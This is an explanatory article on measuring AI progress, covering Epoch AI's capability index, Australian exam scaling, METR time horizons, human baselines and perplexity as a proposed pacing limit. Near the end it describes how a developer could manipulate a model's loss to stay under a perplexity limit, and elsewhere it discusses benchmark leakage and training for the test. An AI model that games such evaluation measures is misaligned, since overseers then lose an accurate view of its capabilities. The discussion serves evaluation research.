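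These results support the idea of a single underlying ability, at least for small open models. No model had more than 14 billion parameters. Most of the benchmarks used short multiple-choice questions, and none included the long practical tasks that define Claudiness. Extending the experiment to the best current models would be hard, because many benchmarks no longer come with practice material and some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to train their models further. Scores after equal preparation show how good a model could become at a task, but someone who plans to use a model as it is needs its present score.

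Training for the test may also affect comparisons between open and closed models. In 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of 8 index points behind the best closed ones, a lag of about four months. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If this inflated the scores of open-weight models by 3 points more than those of closed models, the real gap would be 11 points.

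### Weighting families, refitting and separate scales

One remedy is to give each family the same total weight, so that a developer can't gain influence by releasing more versions. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 models, of which 26 (43%) were Qwen models. Equal weights for the six families would reduce Qwen's share to 17%.

Suppose that eight models from one family score 6 percentage points above prediction on a coding benchmark, while four models from four other families score exactly as predicted. The average deviation is 4 points if each model counts equally, but 1.2 points if each family does. Weighting families equally would therefore change the benchmark's estimated difficulty much less than weighting models equally.

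Model families are hard to define, however. Two models with the same brand name may have little in common, and a model distilled from a competitor's output may be related to the competitor's model. Ho and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose this kind of information. Weighting families equally would also give a minor developer with one model as much influence as OpenAI. A more cautious option is to leave the estimates unchanged and widen the margins of error, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did by treating each family as one group in their significance tests.

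Evaluators can also refit the scale on different subgroups and compare the results. Ho and colleagues dropped some benchmarks at random, refitted the scale 100 times, and found a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. To test population invariance, an evaluator would drop models instead, leaving out one developer's models at a time. If removing the Claude models changed the difficulty of SWE-bench Verified by more than its margin of error, the evaluator would know that the link depended on those models.

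This check needs test-takers from several families on each benchmark. In the four-student example, only the two specialists took Hard, so removing them would leave no scores to check it with. Queensland could split its biology students in half and still have nearly 7,000 in each group, but half of the models on a new benchmark may be too few to fit a curve.

If the results change with the population of models tested, the evaluator can report several scales. Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering show specialisation that its general index doesn't. However, they reuse the general index's benchmark difficulties, so any distortion the test population caused in those difficulties carries over. Epoch AI also notes that its method sets all the indexes to the same level, so they can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

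Each separate scale is based on fewer results, so its margins of error are usually wider. For that reason, Epoch AI publishes a domain score only if a model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain. Separate scales also leave open how much each skill should count. A university must decide this before it can rank applicants, but someone choosing a model to write software can use the coding scale alone.

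## Can scores from different years be compared?

Australian states avoid most of this problem by redoing the scaling each year. New South Wales calculates every course's scaled mean from that year's students alone, so it doesn't matter whether the 2025 chemistry paper was harder than the 2024 one. The state then converts students' totals to ATARs, which are their positions in their whole age group.

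Students can spread their courses over five years, and UAC adds the scaled marks from earlier years to the current ones without rescaling them. UAC therefore treats a scaled mark of 35 from 2023 as equal to a 35 from 2025, which is reasonable as long as the state's students change little in two years.

### Ranking students against people who left school

Before 1998, a student's rank in New South Wales gave their position among the students who qualified for one. Other states did the same, but the share of young people who qualified differed between states, so their ranks weren't comparable. The middle student among those who qualify is ahead of about 83% of their age group if only the strongest third qualifies, but 50% if everyone does.

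In 1998 the states therefore moved to a common scale. In New South Wales, the middle student's rank rose from 50 to about 67, although nobody's marks had improved. The state first compared students with everyone who had taken its Year 10 tests two years earlier. In 2009, when the school leaving age was about to rise from 15 to 17, it began comparing them with everyone who had started Year 7, the first year of secondary school.

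Students who leave school early have no final marks, so a state has to estimate where they would have ranked. Until 2013, New South Wales used its Year 10 tests, the School Certificate, as an anchor. About 60% of the students who took the tests later qualified for an ATAR. Their results from both years gave UAC a common-person link between final-year totals and the whole Year 10 group. The state last held the tests in 2011, and the students who took them that year finished school in 2013, so from 2014 UAC had no Year 10 marks to use.

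It replaced them with a participation curve, which estimates what share of the people at each rank qualified for an ATAR. New South Wales began with a logistic curve based on its results from 2006 to 2013. According to QTAC, all the states now use a curve that Harrison and Hyndman proposed in 2015. Its shape depends only on the participation rate, p, which is the number of qualified students divided by the estimated size of the age group. For rates between 25% and 75%, with x as the ATAR divided by 100:

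t = 1.5 − 2p

share qualified = x³ / t², if x is below t

share qualified = 1 − (1 − x)³ / (1 − t)², if x is above t

Suppose an age group has 60,000 people and half of them qualify. Each of the 2,000 possible ranks then has 30 places. At an ATAR of 90.00, the curve gives qualified students 99.6% of the places, or nearly all 30. They get 15 places at 50.00 and about three at 30.00. The state fills the places from the top in order of students' totals, and the middle qualified student gets an ATAR of about 75. If 60% of the age group qualified, close to the actual rate of 59.6% in New South Wales in 2014, the middle qualified student would get about 70.

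Using the curve means assuming that abler people are more likely to qualify. The Year 10 results supported this, because almost all the students with the highest marks went on to qualify, and the proportion fell as marks fell. Comparing states requires a further assumption, that ability has the same distribution in each of them. QTAC treats the top 5% in Queensland as equal to the top 5% anywhere else. If one state's schools became much better than the others', its ATARs would not show the improvement.

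An ATAR can't show improvement over time either. The top rank goes to one person in 2,000 every year (47 students in New South Wales in 2014), whether or not that year's age group has learned more than the previous year's. A university with a fixed number of places can still choose the best applicants from each year.

### What an annual rank would do to AI models

AI models don't belong to an age group of stable size and ability, and an ATAR-style rank would hide the improvement that people want to measure. For each model in the first column, the table shows what percentage of the other models released in each year had a lower ECI, using Epoch AI's list from September 2026.

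| Model | ECI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 100% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | | 84% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | | | 92% | 40% |

GPT-4's rank fell from first to last in two years, though the model did not change. The best models of 2023 and 2026 would both get the top rank for their year, even though they are 36 index points apart.

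Ranks also depend on how many weak models developers release. If they had released 50 more small models in 2026, all weaker than GPT-5, its figure for that year would have risen from 40% to 68%.

### What two fixed models hold in place

Epoch AI avoids these effects by fixing the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a newer model can score above 150 without lowering GPT-5's score. Other models' scores can still change when new data arrive.

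Suppose the fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0 on its provisional scale, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a newer model at 2.5. The newer model's published score is 160. If poor results on an extra benchmark then lower the estimate for GPT-5 to 1.9, GPT-5's published score stays at 150, but the newer model's rises to 163.3, even though nobody has changed or retested that model. The same correction would raise a model at 200 by almost 8 points, because the error grows with distance from the anchors.

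Past scores have changed. Epoch AI published an earlier list of scores for models released up to December 2025, which can be compared with the scores from September 2026.

| Model | Earlier list | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 94.5 | 98.4 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 | +3.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.5 | 143.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

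Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the first list and slightly behind it in the second. Four of the five new scores are inside their models' earlier 90% intervals, and the fifth, for Claude Haiku 4.5, is just above its interval. The earlier calculation also included models from before 2023, so the changes don't all come from new results. It is therefore better to look up both models in the same list than to compare an ECI published in 2025 with one published in 2026.

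New South Wales doesn't revise old results in this way, so a student's scaled mark from 2023 stands even if later evidence suggests it was too low. This gives students certainty, but it would be a poor rule for an index whose early estimates are based on few scores.

### When a benchmark gets easier or harder

The index gives each benchmark one difficulty for all years, which is right only if the test stays equally hard. If the answers leak, the test can become easier for newer models. Suppose a leak raises a model's score from 50% to 60%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, like WeirdML, the model would look 5 points more capable than it is. On one with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, it would look 2 points more capable. The model's scores on other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless those benchmarks had leaked too.

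Changes in testing software can have the same effect, for example if newer software lets a model run its code and correct its mistakes. The results Ho and colleagues took from outside sources generally came from varying set-ups. An evaluator who changes the software can rerun older open-weight models to see how much easier the test has become, or treat the new version as a separate benchmark.

Drift is hard to notice on a saturated benchmark, although the questions are as hard as before. If a leak raises a strong model's score from 97% to 99%, the change is barely larger than the noise. Evaluators also tend to stop running saturated benchmarks. The difficulty estimate then depends on old models tested with old software, and newer models have to be linked to them through other benchmarks.

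If one benchmark becomes easier over time, evaluators can detect the drift because newer models do better on it than their other scores predict, but they can't detect it from the scores alone if all the benchmarks become easier together. If every benchmark became 5 points easier for models released after 2024, the scores would be the same as if those models were 5 points more capable. Evaluators would need other evidence to distinguish the two, such as results on new questions that no model could have seen.

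### How fast have models improved?

To measure progress, Ho and colleagues used only models that set a new record on their scale when they came out. Since 2023 the record has risen by 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 points on the public index, or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they refitted the scale with random benchmarks left out, 95% of the rates were between 0.43 and 0.64. The choice of period matters more than the choice of benchmarks, since adding the few models from 2019 to 2022 lowered the rate to 0.42.

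They also searched for a date when the rate of progress changed. The best candidate was April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for an alarm.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the true capabilities. Each simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

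An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration. If the probability of an acceleration is 50% before anyone looks at the data, and the method never misses a real one, an alarm raises that probability to only 72% because the false alarm rate is 38%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate further.

Later work has made an acceleration on the index more credible. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and estimated about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, while warning that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data set and checked how well they predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It used four measures:

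- the ECI
- METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people
- an index of mathematics questions
- an index based on WeirdML V2

The first three sped up. The best description was one straight line for earlier models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. A burst of frequent releases could have looked like faster progress, so the researchers also filled in the days between records with a straight line, and the main results held.

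WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on it and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have trained their models heavily, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

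Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rate of increase at 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August, the trend line had reached 164.5 and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5, but the record was still within the 90% prediction interval. The line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with an interval of 165 to 175 for a model that sets a new record then.

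### Is a point worth the same everywhere on the scale?

We can say that progress has doubled in speed only if we assume that a point near 160 represents as much improvement as a point near 130. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that nothing in the data shows that the two are equal.

The essay first points out that the distances between models depend on Epoch AI's choice of the S-shaped curve, but it treats this as a fairly minor problem by itself. The models' ranks correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI scores, so the overall picture hardly depends on the exact distances.

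A more serious problem is the index's assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness. Without it, the scores would show which models are better but not by how much, because we could stretch any part of the scale and still fit the data. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a gain of 14 points triples the odds of success. The same scores could then be described as capability rising by 14 points a year or as capability tripling every year, though only the second description sounds like exponential growth.

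Two fixed points aren't enough to settle this. The essay compares AI measurement with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at the fixed points but disagreed at other temperatures. Physicists eventually found a theory of temperature that didn't depend on any particular liquid, but there is no comparable theory of AI capability.

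The essay offers another explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, and they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. The general scale may have tilted towards these skills just as models with them arrived. In the essay's analysis, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, though the author calls this far from conclusive. If newer benchmarks do separate models more sharply, the fit already allows for it. Older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most models tested on them score near the maximum.

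Epoch AI, however, maintains that equal gains on the index are equally impressive. It has no independent measure to check this against, and one comparison is evidence against it. When Ho and colleagues extended their scale back to GPT-3, they found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was nearly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the oldest models' scores are unreliable.

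A better defence is that the acceleration also appears on other measures. The mathematics index works question by question, so it doesn't depend on one curve for each whole benchmark. But according to the essay, this index and METR's time horizon also combine older material with newer material that separates models more sharply, so all three measures could share the same distortion.

The easiest claim to defend is the narrower one that, on the benchmarks in the index, the odds of success have grown faster since 2024, after allowing for each benchmark's difficulty and slope. To check whether the newer benchmarks caused the faster growth, evaluators could test the record-setting models since 2023 on one fixed set of questions with a wide range of difficulty. WeirdML V2 comes closest to such a test among Epoch AI's four measures. A single straight line fits its results best, but a year of earlier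 results is too little to rule out an acceleration.

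## Can difficulty be fixed without reference to who takes the test?

New South Wales gives students two kinds of mark for the same exams. A scaled mark depends on how the other candidates did, in that course and in their other courses. The mark on a student's certificate depends on written descriptions of what students at each level can do. These descriptions are meant to stay the same from year to year, whoever sits the exam.

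### Marks against a written standard

Certificate marks used to depend on how other students performed too. Until 2000, according to UAC, the exam board adjusted the marks of students who took only the standard two-unit course so that the median was 60 and 1% to 2% of them scored above 90. If one year's students had learned more chemistry than the previous year's, their marks would have looked the same. Since 2001, the exam authority has aligned marks to six performance bands, with separate descriptions for each course. The lowest band ends at 50 and the top band starts at 90.

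Alignment means finding the raw mark that corresponds to each boundary. Suppose experienced markers decide that a student who only just fits the top band's description would get 82 on this year's paper, and that one who only just fits the next band's would get 70. A raw 82 then becomes 90 on the certificate, and a raw 70 becomes 80. If the marks in between are evenly spaced, a raw 76 becomes 85. If next year's paper is harder, the markers should choose lower cut-offs.

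| What changes in chemistry | Certificate marks | Scaled marks |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is harder, and markers adjust the cut-offs correctly | No change | No change |
| All the students learn more chemistry | Rise | No change |
| Markers become more lenient about the bands | Rise | No change |

Because better students and more lenient markers have the same effect on certificate marks, the authority has to keep the markers' judgement steady.

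Certificate marks still aren't comparable between courses, because each course has its own band descriptions. Most course averages are between 70 and 80, which makes the marks look like a common scale.

Like scaled marks, the ECI depends on who takes the test, because its difficulties come from the models' results. To set a standard that doesn't depend on those models, an evaluator needs outside information about the tasks.

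### How long would the task take a person?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, not how long the model takes. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method, which METR has used on 228 software tasks:

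1. Software engineers attempt each task while someone times them, typically about four times per task.
2. METR combines the times of the successful attempts using the geometric mean. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measured time, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead.
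4. AI models attempt the same tasks several times, and a program scores each attempt.
5. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures.

With t as the human time, H as the model's time horizon and b as the slope, the curve is:

ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = b × (log₂ H − log₂ t)

This is the same S-shaped curve as the ECI's, with measured human time in place of estimated difficulty. Suppose the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 33% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks.

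A task's length doesn't change when someone tests a new model, so specialised models can't distort it as they can distort a benchmark's difficulty in the ECI. But the length still depends on who is timed, because an engineer who knows the software well will finish sooner than a newcomer.

METR's first set of tasks ranged in length from one second to 16 hours. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that the time horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days with the old set.

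The horizons of individual models are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, the top of that interval is about 16 months of progress ahead of the bottom. The task set had few very long tasks, and many of their human times were guesses. The best models could already do most of the tasks, so measuring difficulty in hours doesn't prevent saturation.

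METR responded with its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. The update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

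### Errors in the human times

METR's method treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the models' horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon should be 2.3 times as long, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

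Failed attempts are another source of error. If only the fastest engineers finish a task, the average of the successful times is too low for engineers in general. Taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. It would be worse if METR had recruited better engineers for the harder tasks, because the longest times would then be too short relative to the others, making the doubling time wrong too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

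Even perfectly accurate human completion times wouldn't fully capture how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then compared this with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So although hours are easier to understand than index points, each doubling of a model's time horizon is not an equal step in capability. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

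### Converting the ECI into hours

If the ECI and the time horizon measure much the same thing, evaluators could estimate a horizon for a model that METR hasn't tested. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between the two, with an R² of 0.85. As with the correlations between benchmarks, a wide range of release dates probably raises this figure.

The two trends give a rough conversion between the horizon and the ECI. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, and the record on the ECI has risen by about 13 points a year since 2023. One doubling therefore corresponds to about 5 points, so small differences on the index correspond to large differences in hours. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, from 159.3 to 165.8, would cover horizons that differ by a factor of about 2.6, before allowing for any error in the conversion.

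*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data on how AI performs on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

Naam concludes that the influential charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. The charts shouldn't be read as forecasts of how long a model can work unaided in an office, but the comparison doesn't show that METR's results on its own tasks are wrong. Most of those tasks had clear instructions and a program to check the answer, whereas work inside a company is messier, so two tasks that take a person four hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

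### People as test-takers on the capability scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make Epoch AI's scale easier to interpret by adding people to it. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks and treated each group of people as another model. It reported the results on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, where GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the lab's version.

| Group | Estimated capability | Compared with AI models |
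|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

The lab extended the trend in a straight line and predicted that models would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. It warns that a model at expert level on these benchmarks can't necessarily replace an expert at work.

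The human data are also very sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. Top performers have two technical and scientific results: 90% on GeoBench by a top player, and 90% on MATH by a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody knows how either would do on the other's test. On GPQA Diamond, one group of experts scored 81% and another 70%. After correction for guessing, that difference alone would amount to 7 index points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1.

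The sensible order in the table also depends on which benchmarks the lab used. It left out eight of the 38, mainly because they are easy for people and have been hard for models. In published tests, average humans scored 77% on ARC-AGI and 100% on VPCT, the visual physics puzzles. When the lab kept all 38 benchmarks, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

This happened because the groups had taken different tests. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the fit rated as difficult because models did badly on them. The experts had mostly taken hard science tests, which nobody had given to average people. After the lab filled some of the gaps with its own estimates, most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than they should have.

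Better data would help, but people and models would still find different tasks hard. In the lab's later version with four abilities, the best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge but behind the experts on abstract puzzles. "Expert level" therefore has to be specified by subject, as a certificate mark is in New South Wales.

### Rating what a question demands

Evaluators can also judge a question's difficulty from its content, before anyone has answered it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025) introduced ADELE, a set of 18 written scales for the demands that a question makes, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it needs. A language model rates each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for a very high one. A question about a rare enzyme might get a 4 for knowledge and a 1 for reasoning.

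A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. In a test with 15 language models and 63 tasks, the demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that worked directly from the questions' text, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

This approach is the closest to the performance bands, since both rely on written descriptions. Unlike IRT, it can place a new question on a scale before any models have answered it. But it has the bands' main limitation, because a 3 for knowledge doesn't mean the same as a 3 for reasoning.

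The ratings can also miss what makes a task hard for AI. Someone who judged ARC-AGI by human standards would rate most of its puzzles as easy, but models struggled with them for years. An evaluator can find such mistakes by comparing the ratings with models' results, but if the evaluator then changes the ratings to match, difficulty again depends on which models took the test.

### Predicting text as a test for every model

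Evaluators could give every model the same test instead of estimating the difficulty of many. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing models by how well they predict text. He wants AI developers to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To test a model afterwards, an evaluator takes text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next:

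loss = average of −ln p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 50% and 12.5%, its loss would be (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39 and its perplexity would be 4. It would have predicted the text as well as if it had chosen evenly among four options for each token. The loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on part of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Cotra and Denain calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the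 loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Using this as a yardstick avoids many of the problems with linking benchmarks. The results table has one column and no empty cells. A new model can't change an older model's score, and the evaluator doesn't have to estimate difficulties or assume a curve.

But all the models have to predict the same text, and the loss per token also depends on how a model divides that text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*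 (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not account for a change in how text is divided between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organisation could fairly easily prepare a shared set of texts. They worry more about manipulation. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text would be infinite. A developer trying to stay within a perplexity limit could use a less obvious version of this trick to raise its model's loss. In a ranking, developers would instead want lower losses, and could get them by training on text similar to the test.

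The most serious objection is that the loss covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to solve problems and work as an assistant. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes two problems that Anthropic raised. Developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite the alignment problems it brings, and they could use the time under the limit to find better ways to train models.

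OpenAI's models show that similar losses can accompany very different capabilities. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are 27 points apart on the ECI. Ranking models by loss would have hidden most of OpenAI's progress over nearly three years.

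Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this gap for open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar for code, web text and other material. If it also held for closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, about 7 of the 14 ECI points that the best reasoning models gain each year would come without any improvement in loss.

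The loss also doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but Pachocki lists the weak connection to practical evaluations as one of the proposal's difficulties. Researchers had to test a model with a loss of 0.76 on mathematics before they learned that it could produce new mathematics.
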